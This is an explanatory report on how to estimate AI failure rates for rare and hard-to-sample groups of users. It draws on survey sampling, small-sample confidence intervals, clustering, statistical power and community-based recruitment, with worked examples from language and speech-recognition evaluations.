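# Estimating AI failure rates for rare and hard-to-sample groups of users

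## Who is missing from standard tests, and what is to be estimated

An AI system's failure rate is the share of interactions, for a given population and set of tasks, in which its answer or action is wrong, harmful or useless by a given criterion. Developers mostly measure it on prompts and people that are easy to find, such as public question sets, paid online workers and website visitors. Failure rates are therefore poorly known for speakers of small languages or non-standard dialects, and for other people whom evaluators seldom meet. Much of what evaluators can do about this gap comes from survey statisticians, who have worked for decades on how to question people who are hard to find.

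In an invented example, a chatbot fails in 5% of all interactions. One group makes up 1% of its users, everyone uses it equally often, and it fails 40% of the time for this group. Out of 10,000 interactions, 100 come from the group and 40 of those fail. The other 9,900 produce 460 failures, a rate of 4.65%. If the developer fixed the problems specific to the group, so that its failure rate matched everyone else's, the overall rate would drop from 5% to 4.65%. A report in whole percentages would show 5% both before and after. If the group's failure rate instead doubled to 80%, the overall rate would rise to 5.4%.

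A similar pattern appears in real data. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering, collected 400 open-ended answers in each of nine languages and counted how often a model refused outright. GPT-4o, now an old model, refused 16 times in 3,600 (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili (1.5% of questions) or Zulu (2.0%). It never refused in English. Newer models hardly refused at all (0.06% for GPT-5.4). These figures leave out other failures, such as confident wrong answers in Zulu.

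### Rare groups and hard-to-sample groups

A group is rare if few people belong to it. Leonard (2023), in *Reconsidering Hard-to-Survey Populations, Representativity & Representation in Surveys*, follows older work on sampling in setting the threshold at under 10% of the population. The paper describes a group as hard to survey if including its members takes more time, effort or money than including the average person. According to Kalton (2014), hard-to-sample populations are commonly, but not always, rare ones without a list of their own. Airline pilots, for example, are rare but easy to sample because a licensing authority keeps a register of them. A group can also be missing from AI data without being rare. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points to languages of poorer countries that have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence on the web.

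People are hard to identify when their group has no clear boundary or when they have reasons not to declare themselves. Speakers of a stigmatised dialect may switch to the standard language when a stranger questions them, and an evaluator who relies on what they write or report will group them with everyone else. This matters because the dialect can change the result. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge in language models, cites tests in which models often failed at reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardised English. People who write English as a second language are also hard to identify, since a breakdown by language puts them under "English".

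Other groups are easy enough to define but hard to reach. Someone without a reliable connection will not see an online recruitment notice, and may lose the connection halfway through a test. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, put the price of a five-gigabyte mobile data package in low-income countries at more than 15% of the average person's total budget. Unless the study pays for the data, an hour of chatting costs participants money.

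People who are busy or have little trust are hard to persuade to take part. Speakers of a small language, for example, may decline a request because outsiders have collected their texts and recordings before without giving them a say. The Associated Press article *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) describes one response, the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform on which communities share language data on their own terms.

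Study procedures also exclude some people who agree to take part. A person with a speech impairment may be glad to test a voice assistant, but if the study discards recordings that its software cannot transcribe, it discards the failures it was meant to find. Written instructions and rating forms similarly exclude people with little schooling.

Most groups present several of these difficulties at once. In Leonard's fieldwork, Afro-Germans, Portuguese Germans and Afghan refugees in Turkey each presented every difficulty she names, including a fifth, the lack of a usable list of members. Solving one difficulty may therefore not be enough to include someone. For example, paying for mobile data does not help somebody who cannot read the consent form.

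### Sampling people and sampling prompts

In survey statistics, the *target population* is the group the evaluator wants to learn about, which here means everyone whose failure rate is of interest, including people who are hard to find. (People who do not use AI at all have no interactions to count and raise a separate problem.) The *sampling frame* is the list or procedure from which the evaluator draws the sample, so anyone missing from it cannot be sampled. Frames usually leave out part of the target population, sometimes by design. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives two reasons for leaving people out, the cost of working in remote areas and the difficulty of identifying and contacting some people.

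The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a given person or conversation enters the sample. In a *probability sample*, the evaluator knows this chance for every unit, and it is always above zero. The evaluator can therefore correct the estimate for having deliberately sampled some groups more heavily than others. For example, if speakers of one language had a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled and everyone else had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the evaluator counts each sampled speaker of that language as 100 people and every other sampled person as 1,000.

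*Selection bias* is error that arises because the chance of being in the sample is related to the outcome. In the invented group with a 40% failure rate, suppose that half the members have a good connection and a failure rate of 20%, while the other half have a poor connection and a failure rate of 60%. An online panel that reaches only the well-connected half will give an estimate of about 20% for the whole group. Increasing the panel from 50 participants to 50,000 will make the estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 40%.

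An AI evaluation samples both people and prompts, whereas an opinion poll usually samples only people because it asks everyone the same questions. Either sample can be flawed even if the other is sound. The inclusion probability of an interaction is the chance of sampling the person multiplied by the chance of sampling that prompt from all of that person's prompts. If a panel includes a given woman with probability 1 in 500, and the study records 3 of the 60 requests she makes that month, chosen at random, then each request has a 1/500 × 3/60, or 1 in 10,000, chance of being included. If the evaluator writes the prompts instead, the second factor is zero for any of her requests that the evaluator did not think of, however carefully the panel was recruited.

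Public collections of conversations contain real prompts rather than invented ones, but the people in them are self-selected. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection associated with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. English was the language of 76.3% of the conversations and an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. If the conversations had matched the languages of internet users, about 31 would have been in Arabic and 29 in Hindi. A sample of 6,000 from the same collection might include ten in each of the three languages, but these would still come from the kind of speakers who visit a model-comparison site.

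### The group's own tasks and the same tasks as everyone else

Even with perfect samples of people and prompts, "the failure rate for this group" could mean either the rate on the tasks its members bring to the system (the own-task rate) or the rate they would get on the tasks everyone else brings (the same-task rate). The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers, treating every request as either simple or hard.

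| | Failures on simple requests | Failures on hard requests | Hard requests among own tasks | Own-task failure rate | Failure rate on everyone else's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 5% | 30% | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| People who mostly need help with official forms | 5% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Dialect speakers who have given up on hard requests | 6% | 36% | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |

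The people with the official forms have a far higher own-task failure rate, but each of their requests is just as likely to fail as the same request from anyone else. The dialect speakers get worse results on both kinds of request, and their own-task failure rate matches the majority's only because they have stopped making the requests the system handles badly.

Groups can have different failure rates on their own tasks even if their rates would be equal on the same tasks. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. (Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each group.) They ask whether the best possible predictor, with unlimited and representative data, would perform equally well for all groups, and find that this isn't guaranteed in any of the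 six settings they analyse. Some inputs are harder to predict from than others, and a group with more of the hard inputs has more errors. If inputs lead to outcomes in the same way in every group, the different mix of inputs explains the whole gap. The paper covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from data about a person, so applying it to chatbots is an extension, but the core argument is about averages and should carry over.

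To check for this they propose a controlled evaluation. The evaluator computes performance over the whole population, but weights the cases so that the mix of inputs matches the group's. With *m* as the score for one case (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and *Mₐ* as the reweighted average, the statistic for group *a* is

*Tₐ* = E[*m* | group *a*] − *Mₐ*

For the people with the official forms, both terms are 20% and *T* is zero. For the dialect speakers, applying the majority's failure rates to their mix of requests gives 6.25%, so *T* is about 1.25 percentage points, even though their own-task rate looks ordinary. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps when the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally did not explain the gaps when it predicted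 enrolment in public health insurance.

A *T* of zero does not rule out a fault in the model. If a developer trained a model on very little text about official forms, it would be bad at forms for everybody. The group that needs forms would suffer most, but *T* would be zero because the few outsiders who ask about forms would get equally bad answers. Pfohl and colleagues point out that controlling for inputs cannot separate poor fit caused by underrepresentation from a difficulty that no model could remove.

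Language makes this problem harder. If the wording of a prompt counts as part of the input, then prompts in Zulu have no counterpart among English speakers, and reweighting can only compare Zulu prompts with other Zulu prompts. To make a meaningful same-task comparison, the evaluator has to define the task by what the person wants and let the language vary. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) did this for fluency, turning real writing requests into 190,911 variants of differing fluency and running them through 34 open-weight models. Answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. The prompts' vocabulary and rhetorical quality carried over into the answers, but their misspellings did not.

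That design lets a developer test whether the same request gets a worse result when it comes from these people. A health ministry deciding whether to offer a chatbot in a district needs the own-task rate, because it wants to know how often people there will get a wrong or useless result. Measuring that rate requires knowing what they were trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (2026) paired transcripts with users' notes on the outcome and found failures in 45 of 194 conversations (23.1%). Most of these failures could be recognised only by reading the note alongside the transcript.

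### How often anyone tests for unequal performance

Published evaluations rarely report either number. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven topics from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Of the 186 release reports, 121 (65%) had nothing on unequal performance across groups. On this topic, reports from companies averaged 0.70 and reports from academic developers averaged 1.62. The quarterly average moved between 0.5 and 1.0 from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, with no clear upward trend.

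Third-party evaluations appear to do much better than developers' reports, averaging 2.64 over all seven topics compared with 0.77. The estimated gap was widest for unequal performance, where the odds of a higher grade were roughly a hundred times lower for a developer's report. Some of the difference comes from how the sources were sampled. Reuel and colleagues collected release reports whether or not they covered the topic, but they found outside studies largely by searching for the topic, and a study found by searching for "fairness" is unlikely to get a zero. This is selection bias of the kind defined above, and it does not affect the 65% figure.

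A high grade also does not mean that anyone tested a small group, because the grades reward detail. For example, a thorough comparison of English with French could earn a 3. Outside evaluators also concentrate on prominent models from the United States and China. One developer told the interviewers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

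World Bank figures from 2026 indicate which languages untested people are likely to speak. Mahler and colleagues report that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, and that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have far too little text online. They infer from this shortage that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in those languages, but they did not measure failures. Usage records would not easily fill the gap, because in May 2025 visits to ChatGPT per internet user were nearly 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income countries, and in 2023 fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search.

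These populations may soon start using AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends low-cost AI tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. In September 2026 some 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, adopted the goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language within five years. Their statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, acknowledges that these languages are scarce in both benchmarks and training data, and it lists new benchmarks among the work to speed up within the next year. Such benchmarks would need to catch errors like the one in Pollard's report on the coalition, where a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her water has broken and the English translation has her throwing water away.

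## What a small sample can show about a failure rate

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a rate estimated from a sample. If an evaluator drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*. Intervals account only for random variation between samples, not for selection bias.

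### Intervals when failures are few

The usual interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats observed rates as if they fell in a symmetric bell curve around the true rate. For an observed failure rate *p* in *n* independent answers, it is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 2 failures in 12 answers, this formula gives an interval from −4% to 38%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 0%, but 12 good answers don't prove that the system never fails. The distribution of a small count is lopsided because the count can't go below zero, and the formula calculates its margin from the observed rate, which is itself uncertain.

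Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated how often such intervals contain the true rate. When the true failure rate was 5%, coverage was 66% for samples of 20 and 40% for samples of 10. Coverage is so low for samples of 10 because ten answers contain no failure 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate. The basic bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, did no better, since resampling ten good answers produces only good answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 items, coverage was 92.5% instead of the intended 95%.

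The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It includes every failure rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, and it calculates the margin from each candidate rate rather than from the observed one. This has roughly the same effect as adding two failures and two successes to the data. For 2 failures in 12 answers, the interval runs from 4.7% to 44.8%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it or a simple Bayesian interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes the Wilson interval's coverage as close to 95% with as few as three trials. That is too optimistic for rare failures. Anglin found coverage of 89% in the worst case (11 answers and a failure rate of 5%). The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but its coverage never falls below 95%. Any of these is much better than the usual formula, but most published work reports no interval. Arawjo (2026),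 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

When a test finds no failures, an evaluator can still estimate the highest plausible failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Sixty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. The rule gives a one-sided bound. For a two-sided 95% interval, *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the exact upper end as 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 6.0% for 60 trials. To rule out rates above 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 trials without a failure. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, which is still compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 0.75%.

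### Why 200 answers may not be 200 observations

These calculations assume independent answers. But if a voice assistant misunderstands a woman's accent, it will probably misunderstand most of what she says, and her tenth recording adds little to the first nine. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between people rather than within them. It is 0 if people do not differ and 1 if each person's outcomes are all the same. With *m* answers per person, the design effect (the factor by which clustering raises the variance) is

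1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose that 20 speakers enter 10 prompts each and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 200/3.7 ≈ 54 independent answers. If 20% of the answers fail, the margin of error is about ±10.7 percentage points, compared with ±5.5 for 200 independent answers. Unequal sampling weights can widen it further.

Anglin also simulated samples of 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.11. A 95% interval that works well for independent texts covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. Dividing the sample size by the design effect corrected most of the shortfall, and replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier that allows for the small number of people corrected the rest. With 20 people, coverage was 93.0% after the first correction and 94.7% after both.

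The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and ρ varies widely between kinds of cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from shared templates and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. A model's score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. An evaluator who translates ten templates into Zulu and then varies the names and numbers would lose precision in the same way, even with a different speaker for every prompt.

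A study with very few clusters cannot estimate ρ from its own data. Qiu built intervals for the programming tasks by resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the intervals covered the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Taking ρ from earlier evaluations of other systems gave coverage of 94% to 95%. If nobody has run an earlier evaluation in a small language, the evaluator has to take ρ from another group and check how much the conclusions change with other values.

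### The cost of a comparison

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. To tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199

independent observations. Here 0.15 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Telling 10% from 15% takes 686 per group.

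If a group makes up 0.5% of the public, an evaluator who screens people at random needs about 40,000 screenings to find 200 members, even if every member agrees to take part. Majority speakers are easy to find, and testing more of them can reduce this number. If the evaluator already knows the majority's 10% failure rate almost exactly, about 86 observations from the rare group are enough, which takes about 17,000 screenings.

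### An audit with 12 clips in its smallest group

The audit in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, November 2026) shows how a test set of seemingly reasonable size can leave few examples for estimating a particular error rate. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children, and ran it on 790 test clips from the TikHarm dataset. Only the 200 safe clips could contribute to the false-positive rate, because a false positive is a safe clip that the classifier flags.

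| Detected language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

The largest gap, 8 percentage points, was between English clips and clips in no identified language, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.59). Chance could easily produce such a gap between groups with equal rates, but this result does not show that the rates are equal. In the audit's simulation, the comparison had about 11% power, so it would miss a real gap of this size about nine times out of ten. For 80% power, the classifier would have had to flag 45% to 50% of safe clips in the unidentified group.

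Low power would also have distorted a positive result. The classifier flagged 4 of the 46 English clips, so it would have had to flag at least 4 of the other 12 for the gap to be significant. Any significant gap would have been about 25 points or more, three times the one observed.

Subasi and Chudziak found a significant difference between languages at an earlier stage, in how much of each clip's text reaches the classifier, where they could use far more clips. The classifier processes at most 64 word fragments per clip, which keeps a median of 57% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76% in English ones. They did not show that this difference changes any decision, and the false-positive rates for the two languages were only about a percentage point apart. The 12 unidentified clips are not a language community, since all they have in common is that the software could not identify their language.

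### Do small test sets make models look too good?

Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, studied how many items are needed to test a model in a given language. They used AfriXNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For 16 languages and two models, they drew random subsets of 50 to 500 items and averaged the accuracy over repeated draws. They found that results varied most for the smallest subsets, and they advise using at least 300 items.

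They also conclude that small subsets systematically overestimate accuracy because they contain too few hard items. One model, AfroXLM-R, did score higher on 50 items than on 500 in all 16 languages, and the other, XLM-R, did in 12. But if the subsets are random, a lack of hard items can't explain this. Every item has the same chance of selection, so a subset of 50 contains, on average, the same share of hard items as the whole test.

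Both models scored close to 33%, about what guessing would score on a test with three equally common answers. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, ran the same version of XLM-R on AfriXNLI and got 97.8% in Swahili, where the model may have seen the test items in training, and an average of 52.3% in 15 other languages. Ogunade warns that this version lists its three answers in the reverse of the usual order, and that comparing outputs without correcting for this "fails silently". The reversal swaps "implies" and "contradicts" but leaves "neither" in place, so a nearly perfect model would get credit only for the "neither" items, a third of the test. Tiwari and colleagues report 33.1% for Swahili at 500 items, so an uncorrected reversal is the likely explanation, though nobody has confirmed it.

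AfroXLM-R probably had a different problem. It was trained to fill in missing words, and Tiwari and colleagues describe no training on the sentence task. Its scores are typical of a model that gives nearly every item the same answer. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), the project that produced AfriXNLI, reports that a related model averaged 65.7% after training on English examples of the task.

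If a model always gives the same answer, its accuracy is the share of items for which that answer is correct. AfriXNLI consists of the same items translated into each language, with the same correct answers. If the researchers' code picked the same item numbers for every language, as it would with a fixed random seed, the samples for all 16 languages had the same chance mix of correct answers. The researchers also seem to have drawn only three samples of 50 items, because nearly all the averages at that size are whole multiples of 1/150. For a model that always gives the same answer, the average accuracy over three such samples has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. AfroXLM-R averaged 38.0% across languages at 50 items and 32.9% at 500, a difference well within what one set of three samples can produce by chance. Agreement across all 16 languages would be strong evidence if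 their results were independent, but they are closer to one observation repeated 16 times.

The advice to use 300 items is still sensible, since 300 independent items give a margin of at most ±5.7 points. However, the results steadied at larger sizes partly because the test has only 600 items. Any two subsets of 500 share at least 400 items and so cannot differ much. Accuracy estimates from subsets of that size vary only about 40% as much as they would with fresh items each time, so they look more precise than they are. Qiu found the same effect in the mathematics problems, where ignoring the limited pool made predictions of the spread wrong by 13% to 21%.

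### More speakers or more prompts per speaker

A fixed number of answers gives a more precise estimate when it comes from more people. In Anglin's example of 400 texts with a success rate of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, the margin is ±4.3 points with 10 texts per person and ±9.3 with 50. But in a rare group, finding the people may cost much more than collecting their answers. The table shows what it would take to match 199 independent answers in an invented group that makes up 0.5% of the public, with ρ at 0.3.

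| Prompts per speaker | Speakers needed | Answers to grade | Screenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 199 | 39,800 |
| 5 | 88 | 440 | 17,600 |
| 10 | 74 | 740 | 14,800 |
| 50 | 63 | 3,150 | 12,600 |

Using five prompts per speaker instead of one saves more than half the screenings, but going from 10 to 50 saves few and quadruples the grading. At least 60 speakers are needed, however many prompts are used. If finding a speaker costs *C* and collecting and grading an answer costs *c*, the cheapest number of prompts per speaker is √((*C*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.3, that is about 5 prompts if a speaker costs 10 times as much as an answer, and about 15 if a speaker costs 100 times as much.

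### False alarms from testing many groups

An evaluator tests 20 languages for unequal performance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent and the system treats every language alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The gap between the best and worst observed failure rates is misleading too. If 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 10% and contribute 50 independent answers each, that gap will typically be about 16 percentage points.

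Subasi and Chudziak guarded against this with the Holm correction. With six comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5 and so on. The procedure stops at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold. With 20 comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.0025, so telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 380 observations per group instead of 199. Arawjo warns that familiar corrections can be too strict when comparisons share the same test items, as they do in a translated test.

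Stricter thresholds also make it easier to miss a real problem in a small group. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing a few important comparisons in advance and checking any other large gaps in a new sample, or by using models that pool information across groups.

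## Recruiting from lists, places and online panels

The sample sizes calculated so far are based on random selection from the group, but there is no register of dialect speakers or people with slurred speech. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* describes how surveys have sampled rare groups without a register. The methods range from large-scale screening to combining several lists, and each leaves out different people.

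### Screening, and sampling some districts more heavily

To screen, the evaluator draws a random sample from a list of nearly everybody, such as all home addresses. The evaluator asks the people sampled a few short questions to find out who belongs to the group, then invites those who do to test the system. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* describes random sampling as the most rigorous approach and by far the most expensive. Many of the people invited never respond, so the number of people to contact is higher than the screening figures above.

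Screening misses people who have no fixed address, don't answer strangers or keep their membership to themselves. A screener who speaks only the majority language also misses many of the minority-language speakers the study is meant to cover. Better design can reach some of these people. *Representing the populations* (2014), a book chapter on surveys of particular groups, cites evidence that ethnic minorities may take part as often as the majority when someone who speaks their language contacts them.

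Oversampling districts where the group is common reduces the number of screenings. The evaluator uses census or school figures to sort districts by the group's share of residents, then samples districts with larger shares at a higher rate. If screening is the main cost and outcomes vary about equally in every district, the best rate is proportional to the square root of that share. A district where 16% of residents belong to the group should therefore have four times the sampling rate of a district where 1% do.

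The saving depends on what share of the group lives in the dense districts. If these districts hold 5% of a country's residents and 80% of the group, the best design needs about 60% fewer screenings than an even sample of the whole country for the same precision. If they hold only 20% of the group, it needs about 6% fewer. Skipping the sparse districts would save far more, but people there would have no chance of being selected, and they may well have a different failure rate. For example, speakers of a minority language who live among the majority may mix the two languages more often.

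### Weighting answers by the chance of selection

An oversampled study contains too many people from dense districts, and the evaluator has to undo this in the analysis. The usual tool is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use as the baseline for estimating AI performance group by group. For a group of *N* people who each enter one prompt, it is

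estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

The sum runs over the people in the sample. *yᵢ* is 1 if the system failed person *i* and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is that person's inclusion probability. With a probability sample, the estimates average to the true rate over many repeated samples, however the failures are spread.

The table gives an invented example with 10,000 speakers of a small language.

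| | Speakers | Sampled | Chance of selection | Each counts as | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense districts | 2,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 | 20 people | 10 | 10% |
| Scattered elsewhere | 8,000 | 50 | 1 in 160 | 160 people | 15 | 30% |

The raw failure rate is 25 out of 150, or 16.7%. The weighted rate is (10 × 20 + 15 × 160)/10,000, or 26%. The raw rate is too low because two thirds of the sample comes from districts where only a fifth of the speakers live, and the system works better there.

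Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. With *w* for each person's weight, a common approximation of the design effect is

*n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)² = 150 × 1,320,000 / 10,000² ≈ 1.98

so the 150 answers are worth about 76 from a simple random sample. The approximation treats the weights as unrelated to the outcome, which isn't true here. Calculating the variance separately for the two kinds of district gives a design effect of about 2.1 and a margin of ±10 percentage points around the 26%. The unweighted rate has a margin of only ±6 points, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

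### Several lists, and places where people meet

Recruiting from a list of likely members is much cheaper than screening. Data companies sell lists of people with Korean surnames, for example, and newspapers in minority languages have subscriber lists. But such lists are rarely a fair sample of the group. When Pew Research Center surveyed Asian Americans in 2022 and 2023, 24% of the participants from surname lists had been born in the United States, compared with 30% of all Asian Americans and 31% of the participants from a random sample of addresses. The lists miss people who have an anglicised surname or took a spouse's name. They also miss many young and poor people, because the companies build them largely from credit records. These gaps could matter a great deal for an AI evaluation, because age, income and time in the country all affect how people write to a chatbot.

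Evaluators can combine a list with a general sample of addresses, so that the list supplies most of the participants and the addresses supply the people who are not on it. Someone on both has two chances of selection:

*π* = 1 − (1 − *π*_address) × (1 − *π*_list)

If the evaluator samples 1 address in 1,000 and 1 listed person in 50, a listed person has about a 2.1% chance of being sampled and counts as 48 people, while an unlisted person counts as 1,000. To apply these weights, the evaluator must find out whether each participant is on the list, including those sampled by address. A few unlisted people can then dominate the result, as the scattered speakers did above. The method also works with more than two lists, but it misses anyone who is on none of them. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, discusses extensions in which one of the sources is not a probability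 sample, and warns that they need strong assumptions.

Some groups have no list but do gather, for example at a market, a place of worship or a day centre. In time-location sampling, the evaluator lists the places and hours at which members meet, draws some of these slots at random and approaches, say, every tenth person there. Someone who comes to the market five days a week is five times as likely to be there on a randomly chosen day as someone who comes once a week, so the evaluator asks participants how often they come and gives regulars a smaller weight. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who never come. This is a serious gap in a test of voice assistants, because people who are confined to their homes may depend on such a product more than anyone at the day centre.

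### Recruiting through community organisations

Many members of small groups will take part only if someone they trust invites them. Lee, Bulgar-Medina and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies for Increasing Asian American, Native Hawaiian, and Pacific Islander Representation*, reviewed earlier research and interviewed 15 experts about why people in these communities avoid surveys. The main reasons were unfamiliarity with surveys, distrust of the people who run them, and poor or missing translations. Some communities had seen researchers collect data and never return with the results. The experts recommended working with community organisations from the planning stage, but Lee and colleagues caution that a community may have no single organisation that everyone knows and trusts.

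Recruiting through organisations also over-represents the people most involved with them. For example, Pew Research Center notes that a telephone survey of church members would greatly overestimate how often Americans attend religious services. Members of a disability association may similarly have had more help setting up their devices than people with the same impairment who have never heard of the association.

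A British study shows what this kind of recruitment can achieve. The Evidence for Equality National Survey (EVENS) questioned 14,221 people in 2021, more than 9,000 of them from ethnic and religious minorities. Horn, Finney and colleagues (2026), in *Recruiting Ethnic and Religious Minorities in a Large National Nonprobability Online Survey*, describe how 12 voluntary organisations helped to write the questionnaire and find participants. Each organisation chose its own methods, and the researchers did not monitor them, so nobody knows how many people received an invitation or turned it down. Horn and colleagues call this a "black box". To see inside it, they analysed what people who had joined through the open website said about how they had heard of the study. Organisations got 975 mentions and word of mouth got 964, and only 9% of respondents named more than one route. (Some participants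 also recruited their own acquaintances, a method with its own statistics.)

Social media was a prominent recruitment route for Chinese, Eastern European and Irish participants, while Gypsy, Traveller and Roma participants came mainly through organisations. A web form would not have worked for many of the latter because of limited literacy, little experience with digital devices and distrust of data collectors. The organisation Friends, Families and Travellers therefore recruited members of these communities as interviewers, and the research team trained them to conduct the survey in person on mobile devices.

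EVENS makes a good case for recruiting without a probability sample when the alternative is to have almost no data on a group. It is weaker evidence that community recruitment can bring in large numbers, since 10,815 of the participants (76%) came from existing survey panels. In an AI evaluation, if one group joined through social media and another through face-to-face interviewers, a gap between their failure rates could come from the recruitment instead of the system. Horn and colleagues had too few participants per route to check how representative each route was. An evaluator who recruits this way can show that certain failures happen and collect examples of them, but can't give a trustworthy margin of error for the failure rate.

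### Speech recognition tests with recruited speakers

People with impaired speech are a typical hard-to-sample group, because they have no common register and ordinary recordings rarely include them. For *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages*, Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) recruited 57 Akan speakers with impaired speech in Ghana, with help from speech therapists and local organisations. Of these, 53 had speech affected by cerebral palsy, three stammered and one had a cleft palate. Online recording attracted few people, and many participants could not use the app alone. The team eventually assigned a helper to each participant with cerebral palsy. These participants needed about four hours, including breaks, to produce 30 minutes of recordings.

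The *word error rate* is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A model the team had trained on standard Akan speech had a word error rate of 29.3% for new speakers without an impairment. For the 11 test speakers with impairments, the median was 84.6%, with individual rates from 68% to 92%. Eleven speakers is a small sample, but it is enough to show a gap this large. If they were a random sample of speakers with impairments, an interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution would put the median for all such speakers between 79% and 92%. Further training on recordings from other participants reduced the test speakers' error rates by a median of 21.7%, but most stayed above 65%.

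Other errors could make this figure too low or too high. Salihs and colleagues excluded speakers with the most severe impairments from the test and removed 1,672 of the 9,764 recordings after quality checks, so the true error rate may be even higher. But the human transcribers also struggled to understand the recordings, so some of the model's apparent errors were probably theirs.

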